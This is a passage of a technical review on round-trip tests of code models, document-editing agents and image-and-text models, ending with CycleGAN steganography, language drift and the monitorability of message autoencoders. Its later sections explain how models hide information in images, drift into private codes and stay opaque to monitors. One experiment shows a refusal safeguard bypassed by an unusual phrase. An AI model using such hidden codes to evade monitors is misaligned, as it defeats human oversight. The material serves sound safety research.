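| PaLM 2-S\* | 8.5% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 37.6% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 7.3% | 10.6% | 3.3 | 29.3% |
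| PaLM 2-S | 8.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 | 19.5% |

PaLM 2-S\* and Gemini Nano 2 have almost the same round-trip score, but Nano 2 could solve about 15% of the problems without any description, compared with 8.5% for PaLM 2-S\*. Nano 2's descriptions therefore added much less. PaLM 2-S would have done just as well without descriptions.

Round-trip scores have a correlation of 0.96 with the scores from human descriptions, and the correlation is the same on a set of data science problems. Some of this correlation is expected, since both scores depend on the model writing code for the same problems. Model size doesn't explain it, because the three PaLM models are the same size and still rank in the same order on both scores. Round-trip scores are lower partly because HumanEval's descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which the models didn't have to provide in theirs.

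The correlation gives some reason to trust the method on code that has no human descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues then tested 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects. Scores varied widely between projects, with the highest for a collection of textbook algorithms and the lowest for jedi, a tool that analyses Python code. HumanEval's short, self-contained problems reveal little of this variation.

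### What the tests miss

Passing the tests doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent. When Allamanis and colleagues chose code from the 58 projects, they discarded about 40% of the candidates because deleting them changed no test result, so a model could have returned nothing for them and still scored 100%.

*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses imperfect round trips to find such gaps. In mutation testing, programmers change a program slightly and check whether any test fails. Here a model makes the changes by describing the program in English and then rewriting it from the description. If a rewritten program behaves differently but passes every test, the tests have a weakness. Under round-trip correctness, the same program would count as a success because it passes the tests.

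The result also depends on which model reads the description. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model for both steps so that one model's confusing descriptions wouldn't lower another model's score. But this also hides any convention in the descriptions that only that model understands. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), one model describes a whole source file and a separate model rewrites the file from the description, without seeing the original. There, such a convention would make the second model fail. The second model might still have memorized a public file, so the researchers also checked for word-for-word copies of the original and found none in their eleven test files.

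A stricter kind of round trip must return the exact original. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) gave 15 open models the code for four compression algorithms and had them work out the results without running it. The simplest algorithm replaces repeated characters with a count, so "aaab" becomes (a, 3), (b, 1). The best model, QwQ-32B, got 32% of these encodings and 26% of the decodings right. On Huffman coding, which first builds a tree from the frequency of each character, no model produced any correct encodings when given the encoder.

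Maveli and colleagues report that models often pass the two directions separately but fail the combined trip, and conclude that the models' internal representations of the algorithm are inconsistent. The success rates are too low to support this conclusion. If errors in the two directions were independent, a model with these success rates would get both right only about 8% of the time, even if its representation of the algorithm were consistent. The models were also small, with at most 33 billion parameters, and in practice a model with access to a computer would run the code.

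### An edit and its inverse

Most office documents have no unit tests, so *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* checks a model's edits by asking it to undo them. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including Python files, accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles. It contains 310 work environments, each with a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and five to ten pairs of edits. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a fresh context, it is asked to merge the files in date order, which should restore the ledger.

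The researchers ran ten such round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output. They also gave the model related documents it didn't need, like those an office search might return.

For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the contents and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. They also had GPT-5.4 rate the similarity. On documents of about the right length, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores, and language models tended to overlook small errors with serious consequences.

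The table shows how much of the original content six of the 19 models preserved on average.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Python files were an exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a single trip is a poor guide to longer work. But progress has been fast. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table are only 16 months apart, and newer models may well do better.

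### How the damage builds up

In individual runs, a model typically returns the document almost intact for several trips and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in one, although the averages suggest a steady decline. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, single-trip drops of at least 10 points account for 86% of losses, and 62% of runs had no such drop.

The variety of edits matters more than their number. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% of the content when it repeated one edit and its inverse ten times, but 66.9% when the edits varied. Losses from repeated translation at a low temperature levelled off in a similar way. A different edit can disturb a part of the document that earlier edits left alone. But losses continued when the researchers extended the main experiment to 100 interactions by repeating the existing edits, and GPT-5.4 ended with 58.7% of the content preserved.

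All four models in this comparison did worse when given tools to read files, write files and run code. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. However, the researchers used a basic harness. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft's follow-up from May 2026, describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks between steps. It also says that the benchmark doesn't measure whether models complete their tasks.

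### What the score leaves out

A model that returned the document unchanged both times would score 100%. To see how often models took such shortcuts, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. Models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, but attempted only part of it in 16.7%, which probably made those edits easier to undo. GPT-5.4 didn't check whether the edits were correct.

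A round trip can also fail to detect a wrong edit. Suppose a model puts a train ticket in the file for office supplies. When it merges the files by date, the ticket returns to its original place and the ledger matches the original. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say that the score measures how well content survives editing, not how good any single edit is.

A low score is just as hard to interpret, because either step may have caused the damage. For some edits, a tester could find out which one did by replacing one step with an ordinary program. If a script split the ledger correctly and the model still returned a damaged version, the merge must have caused the error.

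Many everyday requests have no inverse. No instruction exactly undoes "make this recipe more appealing", because that request has many acceptable results. Deleting material is also irreversible. The researchers made some edits reversible by having the model keep a record, such as a separate file with the original order of the sections, but the benchmark still covers only precise edits.

### Misread meaning or careless copying?

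A document could be damaged because the model misunderstood the content or the instruction, or because it understood both but lost something while writing out thousands of tokens. DELEGATE-52 is better at detecting the second kind of error, since a round trip can hide a train ticket put in the wrong file but not one that is missing.

Some of the evidence points to copying errors. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions for documents of different lengths. After 20 interactions, it had preserved 91.4% of the shortest documents, which had about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of those with 10,000. An instruction such as "sort by date" is no harder to understand in a longer document. But a longer document also has more entries to sort or classify, so copying errors may not explain the whole drop.

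Other results are harder to explain by copying alone. Models preserved Python files almost perfectly, even though a Python file takes as much copying as a recipe of the same length. Familiarity with the format must play a part, unless the scoring program for Python is more lenient. Missing content caused 70% to 73% of the damage by the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the damage by these stronger models was content that was still present but wrong, which could come from either kind of error.

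GPT-5.2 did worse on tasks that involved splitting and merging or classification, and better on tasks that involved changing short strings of text. But the correlations were all below 0.1 in size, so the type of edit barely helps predict whether a particular round trip will fail.

As a simple control, a tester could have the model reproduce each document without changing anything, then subtract any damage from the damage in the editing task. Another option is to check the edited document directly. *DocOps* (2026) does this for office-style files, testing whether the model made the requested changes and left the rest of the file intact. However, people have to review the instructions and files for each task by hand.

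A benchmark can test understanding more directly by using edits that copying can't solve. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes a fact in a scientific manuscript and requires the model to update other passages that depend on it, including some that never repeat the original wording. On the 461 hardest cases, the best of five systems made about 70% of the necessary updates and the worst about 15%. Find-and-replace scored zero because the researchers had left out every case it could solve.

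Even here, a model may miss an outdated passage because it never considered that passage. A tester could show the model the new fact and the passage together and ask whether they conflict. If the model spots the conflict, it understood the passage but failed to check it while editing. If it sees no conflict, a misreading becomes more likely, and the tester can ask people the same question to see whether they read the passage differently.

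## Do image-and-text models understand the pictures they make?

People can check a picture more easily than a long document, for example by counting the frogs in it. This makes pictures a good place to look for differences between how a model and people interpret the model's output. The round trip needs a unified multimodal model, which can interpret and generate both images and text. The model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about it.

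### One network, two directions

Most unified models combine a language model with parts that turn pictures into vectors and vectors back into pictures. Some, such as Janus-Pro and Emu3, are autoregressive and build a picture by predicting image tokens one after another, as they do with words. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Hybrids such as Show-o and BAGEL write text token by token but generate pictures by diffusion.

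A single model may still use different parts for reading and drawing pictures. Janus-Pro has one encoder for the pictures it interprets and another for the pictures it generates. BAGEL has separate sets of weights, called experts, for the two jobs and shares only some of its parameters between them. Even sharing every part wouldn't guarantee that a model's reading and drawing agree. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LatentUMM*, point out that reading maps pictures to the model's internal vectors, drawing maps vectors to pictures, and ordinary training doesn't coordinate the two mappings.

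Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, tested how separate reading and drawing images are by teaching three models false labels, such as "apple" for a banana. If both tasks used the same association, a model that learned to call a pictured banana an apple would also draw a banana when asked for an apple. But training on reading raised the reading score sharply (0.62 for BAGEL and 0.56 for OmniGen2, on a scale from 0 to 1) and left drawing almost unchanged. Training Show-o on drawing had the opposite effect. The experiments used only about 100 facts, but they suggest that a model can link a word to one thing when it reads images and to another when it draws them. A round trip would expose this mismatch because the return step would not recover the original input.

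### Drawing a picture and then reading it

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) built the most direct round trip of this kind, UniCycle. It has 1,401 prompts from an existing set of drawing instructions called TIIF, with 2,968 questions about details in the prompts. A language model wrote the questions and human annotators checked them. The test then has four steps:

1. The model draws a picture from the prompt.
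2. The model answers each question separately by looking at its picture.
3. A judge model compares each answer with the prompt and a reference answer.
4. The tester combines the results for each prompt into a soft score and a hard score.

Let sₖ be 1 if answer k is right and 0 if it is wrong. (For questions about lettering in the picture, sₖ is the share of keywords the model recovers.) For a prompt with n questions,

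Soft = (1/n) × Σ sₖ

Hard = 1 if every sₖ is 1, and 0 otherwise

BAGEL had an average hard score of 36.6%, Show-o2 36.1% and Janus-Pro 9.9%. These scores look low partly because one wrong answer fails the whole prompt. With about two questions per prompt, a model that got 60% of its answers right would pass about 36% of prompts (0.6²).

A failed prompt doesn't mean that the model misread its picture. Suppose the prompt asks for seven frogs on a lake:

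| Frogs in the picture | Model's answer | UniCycle result | Did the model read its picture correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | Seven | Pass | Yes |
| Seven | Six | Fail | No |
| Six | Six | Fail | Yes |
| Six | Seven | Pass | No |

UniCycle measures whether a model recovers the prompt's details from the picture it made, so the model in the third row fails by reading its picture accurately. In the fourth row, the model recovers "seven" from a picture in which a person sees six, which resembles a private convention. Someone other than the model has to look at the picture to tell these cases apart.

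Janus-Pro's very low score more likely reflects a problem with reading pictures. On short TIIF prompts, a separate model rated its drawings slightly higher than Show-o2's (65.4 against 62.8), yet its UniCycle score was less than a third of Show-o2's. Han and colleagues conclude that Janus-Pro has trouble understanding its own pictures. The judging method might also have lowered its score. In the paper's main text, the judge is a large Qwen3 model, but in an appendix, the tested model judges its own answers, which a weak model might do badly.

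### Testing reading and drawing separately

*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) separates reading errors from drawing errors. The consistency part of its benchmark starts with a picture and a matching caption. The model answers questions about the supplied picture and, separately, draws a new picture from the caption. A judge model then answers the same questions about the new picture. This isn't a strict round trip, because the model never reads what it drew. Janus-Pro 7B answered 95.7% of the questions about supplied pictures correctly, so its trouble on UniCycle was not a general inability to read images.

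Unison gives no credit for agreement based on a wrong reading. If a picture shows five people, and the model counts six and also draws six, it scores zero. Such matching errors would be the best evidence that a model has a private meaning of "five", but the published scores limit how common they can be. Gemini 3 Pro read 98.3% of details correctly, drew 88.1% correctly and did both for 86.9%, which leaves only about 0.5% that it got wrong in both directions. For TokenFlow, a weaker open model, the figure is 4.4%.

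GapEval, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 646 questions, each with two versions that test the same knowledge. The model answers one version in text and the other with a picture, as in "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him." In one task, the model is shown three ducks and two other birds and has to swap the numbers, either in words or in a new picture. GPT-5 mini marks the answers, and its marks matched people's on 92% of a sample of 200. The paper's text mentions nine unified models, but the results table lists eleven.

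Both benchmarks report how often a model is right in both directions, so readers can check whether the two abilities are linked. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, the share of items right in both would be the product of the success rates for each direction.

| Test and model | Right in text | Right in pictures | Right in both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GapEval, world knowledge: BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
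| GapEval, world knowledge: Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| GapEval, world knowledge: GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| GapEval, reasoning: GPT-Image-1 | 73.0% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 40.9% |
| Unison: Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 88.1% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Unison: BAGEL | 96.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% | 79.2% |
| Unison: D-DiT | 86.5% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 56.2% |
| Unison: TokenFlow | 93.0% | 47.1% | 44.5% | 43.8% |

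In most rows, the model succeeded at both tasks hardly more often than the product of its two separate success rates. A link would be hard to detect in Unison, since most models read nearly everything correctly. The GapEval result is more surprising, because differences in difficulty between facts should be enough to make a model fail in both forms together. Yet Wang and colleagues found that BAGEL's success in naming something barely predicted whether it could draw it.

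GPT-Image-1's reasoning score is the exception, but a shared network may not explain it. Hard puzzles are difficult in both pictures and text, and the paper's examples pair GPT-Image-1's pictures with text from a different model, GPT-5 mini.

Judging by the table, D-DiT has a higher consistency score than TokenFlow because it draws better. This is a simpler explanation than Liu and colleagues' suggestion that D-DiT's design is more unified. TokenFlow correctly read about 94% of the details it had drawn correctly, compared with 89% for D-DiT.

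Wang and colleagues summarize their results in a gap score from 0 to 100, using a statistical model that estimates ability separately from difficulty. The score is hard to interpret and less informative than the separate percentages for text and pictures. On the counting task, for example, Emu3.5 got 3% right in text and none in pictures, but its gap score was 93.

### Drawing a poster without being able to describe it

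In one well-known case, a model drew pictures more accurately than it described them. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT with GPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them, both from memory. For the second Harry Potter film, it drew a near copy of the poster but wrote that Harry was holding a wand, when he is holding a sword. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements for an accurate account of the posters, compared with 6% for the pictures. The researchers named the effect after aphasia, a loss of language in people.

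The size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers wrote the requirements. When they found an invented character or object in an answer, they added a requirement that it be absent. The pictures contained no such inventions, so these added requirements counted almost entirely against the text. The descriptions also got details such as the sword wrong, so the contrast is still striking. But the study covers only one product, because Gemini and Grok couldn't reproduce the posters.

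To find out whether this was specific to ChatGPT, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, on synthetic pictures. They changed only the shared language model and froze the parts that encode and decode images, so all the new knowledge had to be in the language model. In one experiment, the models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names. They usually drew each person with the right hair, eyes and accessories, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features.

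The other experiment used 840 abstract pictures and made-up words for shapes, positions, colours and patterns, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The models could draw combinations of words they hadn't seen in training, so they had learned the words and not just memorized pictures. But they could rarely explain the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its pictures, yet when asked which position a word meant, it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

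All the training examples in these experiments went from words to pictures, and none put the meaning into words. Language models have a similar problem with text alone, where learning "A is B" often doesn't teach them "B is A". The result also doesn't show whether ChatGPT understands a poster it has drawn. It might describe the sword correctly if shown the picture. The failure is in describing the poster from memory when given its name.

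The made-up words are a warning to overseers that a model can use a word consistently in pictures without being able to say what it means. Aerni and colleagues created a small example by teaching Janus-Pro to draw feet when it read "secondary balance units", then training it in text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary wording, but only 24% of those that used the odd phrase. The refusal training had never included that phrase, so the experiment shows how a safeguard based on words can miss a meaning its designers don't know about. It doesn't show that models invent such phrases themselves.

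### Does a model read its own pictures best?

A unified model should have an advantage over two specialists if it uses the same concepts for reading and drawing pictures. In *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?*, Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared four unified models with specialists, using 1,000 photographs with detailed captions. They paired every drawing model with every reading model, which helps test whether a model draws things in a way that only it can read. Such a model would recover much more from its own pictures than other reading models would.

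Each caption was turned into a picture, and the picture was turned back into text. A separate model then used that text to answer yes-or-no questions about the original caption. The table shows the share of correct answers. Flux can only make pictures, and Qwen2VL and LLaVA can only read them.

| Model that drew the picture | Same model reads it | Qwen2VL reads it | LLaVA reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
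| Seed-X | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Emu3 | 60.0% | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| VILA-U | 58.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Chameleon | 55.8% | 54.4% | 55.6% |
| Flux | – | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The best pair was Flux and Qwen2VL, two separate specialists. Three of the four unified models read their own pictures better than either specialist reader did, but beat the better of the two by half a point or less. It isn't clear that this small advantage comes from familiarity, because VILA-U beat Qwen2VL by 1.7 points on pictures by another specialist, Stable Diffusion XL, which is more than it did on its own pictures. Other models could recover nearly all of what these models put into their pictures. All the scores are also fairly close to chance (50%), so small effects would be hard to see.

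The trip from photograph to text and back gave a similar result. The best pair, with Qwen2VL as reader and VILA-U as drawer, scored 63.4%, while the best unified model on its own, VILA-U, scored 62.2%. Chung and colleagues note that Seed-X and VILA-U were more consistent with themselves than Chameleon and Emu3, and link this to how the models turn pictures into tokens. Developers matched the image tokens in Seed-X and VILA-U to meaning, whereas those in Chameleon and Emu3 only have to reproduce the picture. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the models also differ in training data and size.

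The researchers also edited the caption or picture midway through the round trip and checked whether the change appeared in the final output. Most unified models handled these edits consistently when they performed both steps themselves, but they often did as well or better when another model performed one of the steps.

### Better at reading or better at drawing?

Several of these studies conclude that unified models understand better than they generate. In *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) describe this as a persistent problem. This finding and the generative AI paradox could both be true, though they sound like opposites, because the paradox compares models with people, while the newer tests compare a model's score for understanding images with its own score for generating them.

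Unison's scenes are too simple to show much of the paradox, though. Gemini 3 Pro read 98.3% of the details correctly, so even a perfect human reader would score less than two points higher.

Reading and drawing scores are also hard to compare directly. Each reading question covers one detail and often comes with a choice of answers, whereas a picture has to get every detail right at once. On GenEval2, a benchmark of prompts with three to ten details each, BLIP-3o 8B scored 59.4 with an ordinary average across details, but 13.5 with a geometric mean, which falls towards zero if any detail is missing. Park and Han found that drawing scores fell sharply on the longest prompts while reading scores stayed fairly stable, and warned against comparing the two directly.

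On some tasks, models do better at drawing the answer than describing it, even when the questions match. On GapEval's instruction-following questions, which ask for a change to a picture, BAGEL was right 76% of the time when it drew the result and 59% when it described it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image also did slightly better with pictures (78% against 73%). In the poster test, the model had to describe something from memory, which is harder than describing a picture in front of it. These results don't support a general rule that one ability comes first.

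### Training a model on its own pictures

Han and colleagues tried to close the gap by training BAGEL on its own output. In their method, UniCorn, the model wrote 5,000 prompts, drew eight pictures for each and scored every picture from 0 to 10. The researchers dropped any prompt whose pictures all scored below 7. They then trained BAGEL to draw the best picture from the prompt, recover the prompt from that picture, predict the scores and turn a poor picture into a better one. They also trained a version of BAGEL on data made with a much larger outside model, Qwen3-VL.

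| Test | BAGEL | UniCorn | BAGEL trained on Qwen3-VL's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniCycle, hard score | 36.6 | 46.5 | 40.0 |
| TIIF, following drawing instructions | 71.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| WISE, drawing with world knowledge | 50.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| OneIG, general drawing | 36.1 | 42.6 | 44.9 |

UniCorn's pictures improved on BAGEL's, as rated by other models. But the version trained on Qwen3-VL's data made pictures about as good as UniCorn's and scored 6.5 points lower on the round trip. Much of UniCorn's gain on UniCycle therefore seems to come from recovering prompts from its own pictures, which part of its training rewards.

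This training could also teach the model to read its own pictures in a way that other models would not. If a prompt asks for seven frogs, the picture shows six, and the model's own scoring misses the error, the model learns to answer "seven" when a picture shows six. Han and colleagues could check for this by having another model answer the UniCycle questions about UniCorn's pictures. If the other model recovered as many details as UniCorn does, the pictures would contain those details.

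UniCorn didn't noticeably improve BAGEL's ability to read images. The model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, went from 52.8 to 53.8. When the researchers trained it only on drawing, the score fell to 23.0. The two abilities therefore overlap enough that training only one can damage the other, even though Wang and colleagues found that new facts barely carry over between them.

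LatentUMM uses an outside reader during training, which makes a private convention less likely. The unified model turns an internal vector z into a picture G(z), and a frozen embedding model φ turns the picture back into a vector. Training reduces the distance

‖z − φ(G(z))‖²

Luo and colleagues also add random noise to z several times, repeat the round trip for each noisy version, and train the model to prefer the one that returns closest to the original. Another term compares the vectors of a caption and its picture. As written in the paper, this term depends only on the frozen model and the training data, so it can't change the unified model.

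The gains were small. BAGEL's score on Unified-Bench, which tests whether content survives generation and rereading, rose from 0.835 to 0.840. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, it rose from 71.3 to 73.6, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 73.1. In one example, BAGEL correctly drew a glass with a spoon, a napkin and a red die, then described the steps for arranging them in the wrong order. LatentUMM described the steps correctly, but the order would have been partly a guess if the picture showed only the finished arrangement.

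Park and Han instead use the model's ability to understand pictures to improve how it generates them. They find where the model locates each phrase of a caption in a training picture, then use those regions to train it to put the right content in the right place. This raised BLIP-3o 8B's geometric mean on GenEval2 from 13.5 to 16.5, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 14.9. The model still left out or confused many of the details in long prompts.

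## Can a round trip succeed when the meaning is wrong?

UniCorn's training rewarded BAGEL for recovering prompts from its own pictures. If a prompt asked for seven frogs and BAGEL drew six, this could teach it to answer "seven" anyway. Nobody has checked whether this happened. But in 2017, researchers found that CycleGAN, an earlier image system whose training also rewarded successful round trips, recovered details that people couldn't see in its pictures.

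### Hidden traces in CycleGAN's maps

CycleGAN learns to translate between two collections of pictures, such as aerial photographs and maps, without any examples that pair a photograph with its map. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) built it from two generators. F turns a photograph into a map, and G turns a map into a photograph. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, and each generator learns to produce pictures that one of the discriminators classifies as real.

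A generator could fool its discriminator with a realistic map of the wrong place. Even if F matched maps to photographs at random, the maps as a group would still look real. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for failing to return to the starting picture, the cycle-consistency loss:

L = E‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, E is the average over a collection, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences between pixels.

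Maps leave out roof colours and individual trees, so many photographs share the same correct map. An ordinary map doesn't give G enough information to restore the original photograph, yet the loss penalises every missing detail. The loss was used in the hope that only a map of the right place would lead back to the right photograph.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that F solved this problem by hiding information about the photograph in the map. Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, but G still put the dots back in the right places.

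When the researchers amplified the contrast of a generated map, faint patterns appeared in areas that had looked blank. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the restored photograph almost as much as adding stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more gradually across the picture did little harm, so most of the information lay in fine, faint variations rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

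They also edited a tree into a photograph of a field, once in each of two places, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding the same change to a map of a different scene didn't reliably produce a tree.

Altering almost any map too slightly for a person to notice could make G produce any chosen photograph. The alteration needed shrank as training went on, which suggests that G was learning to respond to fainter signals.

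Later researchers tried to remove the traces. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) confirmed that the traces appear when many inputs share one correct output, and introduced two defences that reduced them and improved the translations. In *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), Utz, Weise and colleagues used CycleGAN to make microscope images of cell nuclei from masks that outline where the nuclei should be. In one case the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the return generator restored the whole original mask almost perfectly.

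Their remedy removes the finest detail, the top 50% of frequencies, from each generated image before the return step in training. A network trained to find nuclei using the resulting images and the masks recovered from them scored 5.4 percentage points higher on real microscope images than one trained on ordinary CycleGAN output. The generated images still didn't fully match the original masks, but the recovered masks matched the images. When an image lacked a nucleus, its recovered mask lacked it too, which made the error visible.

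### Words that change meaning during training

A filter that removes signals hidden alongside the visible content can't help if the visible content itself takes on a new meaning. Researchers have seen this happen to words in signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A speaker sees something and sends a message to a listener, who acts on the message. Both earn a reward only if the action fits what the speaker saw. Lewis argued that a signal's meaning is simply the convention the two players settle on.

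*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a game with two shapes, two buttons and two messages. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The listener should push the red button for a triangle and the blue one for a square. The players can succeed every time if they both use the words normally or if they both swap the meanings of "red" and "blue".

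Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the ordinary message for the shape, and l the probability that the listener obeys it literally. The success rate is

s × l + (1 − s) × (1 − l)

because two mistakes cancel out. Jacob and colleagues prove that if s + l < 1 at the start, training ends with the words swapped. For example, if s is 0.3 and l is 0.6, the players start with a 46% success rate. Training raises it to 100%, by which time the listener always pushes blue on hearing "push red", although it began by obeying the words more often than not.

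Larger experiments started with models that had already been trained on some English. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one network translate French captions into English and another translate that English into German. They then trained the two together, rewarding only good German. The German improved from 16.3 to 24.5 BLEU, while the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

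In one example, the English message began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second network turned it into a perfect German sentence about a child sitting on a rock. The first network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". No training text linked the two words, so the networks must have formed the convention while training together. Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on this convention. When the researchers trained only the second network and left the English unchanged, the German score still reached 22.4.

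*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested whether people could understand such messages. The speaker described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and the listener had to pick the right one. The table compares three listeners: the partner trained with the speaker, a fixed listener trained on human captions, and people. Guessing would score 50%.

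| How the speaker learned | Partner | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From captions only | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| From the game only | 98% | – | 50% |
| From captions, then the game | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| From both at once | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Choosing among captions from a frozen model | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, while predicting the listener's choice | 83% | 84% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its partner was useless to people. Even the speaker in the fifth row, which could only choose among captions from a fixed model, sometimes shifted a word's meaning, using "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree".

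In a further experiment, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the partner picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two had come to use the caption to signal something extra, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. The partner's advantage over people depended on how much of the system training could change. When training adjusted only the speaker's choice of caption, people did slightly better than the partner (92% against 88%). When it also adjusted how both players processed the pictures, the partner did better than people (96% against 88%).

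### What reduced the drift

Rewarding fluent English helps, but networks can still use a fluent sentence as a private code. Lee and colleagues point out that a speaker could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In their translation game, a fluency reward raised the English score from 12.4 to 21.6. Adding a reward for messages that matched the captioned picture raised it to 23.7, and the researchers saw no more cases like "punk". The German output also improved, so the networks hadn't needed their private code to do well.

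In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) copied the speaker, trained the copy briefly on the game, and had the original speaker imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. They then repeated the process with the updated speaker, using no outside check on meaning. Limiting the imitation makes irregular new habits harder to pass on. In the same translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. The new method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. When the researchers stopped the imitation and continued with ordinary training, the drift began again.

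A listener that works with several speakers is also less likely to drift from the ordinary meanings of words. In the button game, Jacob and colleagues added a second speaker for which the correct buttons were reversed. If both speakers begin with the same habits, their early mistakes push the listener in opposite directions and cancel out. A listener that initially follows the ordinary meanings more than half the time then continues to do so.

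They found a weaker version of this effect in a strategy game, where the speaker chose from 500 instructions written by people. A listener trained with one speaker often built spearmen when told to build swordmen, probably because spearmen were slightly stronger. Training the listener on three versions of the game, each with its own speaker, made this mistake less common but didn't eliminate it.

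### Why the score can't reveal a swap

These cases have a common explanation. Suppose a writer looks into a box and sends one word to a reader, who has to name the object inside. They start with ordinary English and succeed every time. Then the writer replaces each word with another, and the reader learns to reverse the replacement.

| Object in the box | Old message | New message | The reader's answer | What an outsider believes |
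|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | "apple" | "knife" | Apple | Knife |
| Knife | "knife" | "rope" | Knife | Rope |
| Rope | "rope" | "apple" | Rope | Apple |

The round trip still scores three out of three, but the outsider is now wrong every time. There are six ways to match three words to three objects, and the round trip gets a perfect score with all of them.

The argument also works for long texts and imperfect readers. Let F be the writer, G the reader and σ a relabelling that gives every message a different replacement. The new writer sends σ(F(x)). The new reader applies the reverse relabelling, σ⁻¹, before reading as before. The result is

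G(σ⁻¹(σ(F(x)))) = G(F(x))

The output is the same for every x, so any score that compares only the input with the output is also the same. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) proves a similar result for images. If one of the collections can be rearranged without changing its overall distribution, any perfect pair of generators can be turned into a different perfect pair.

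Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this argument into two propositions about oversight. The first is the result above. If J is any score that depends only on the complete round trip, then

J(σ∘F, G∘σ⁻¹) = J(F, G)

where ∘ means applying one step after another. The second proposition concerns a monitor M, a person or model that reads the message and tries to tell a true account from false ones. If J_M is the monitor's success rate, then

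J_M(σ∘F) = J_{M∘σ}(F)

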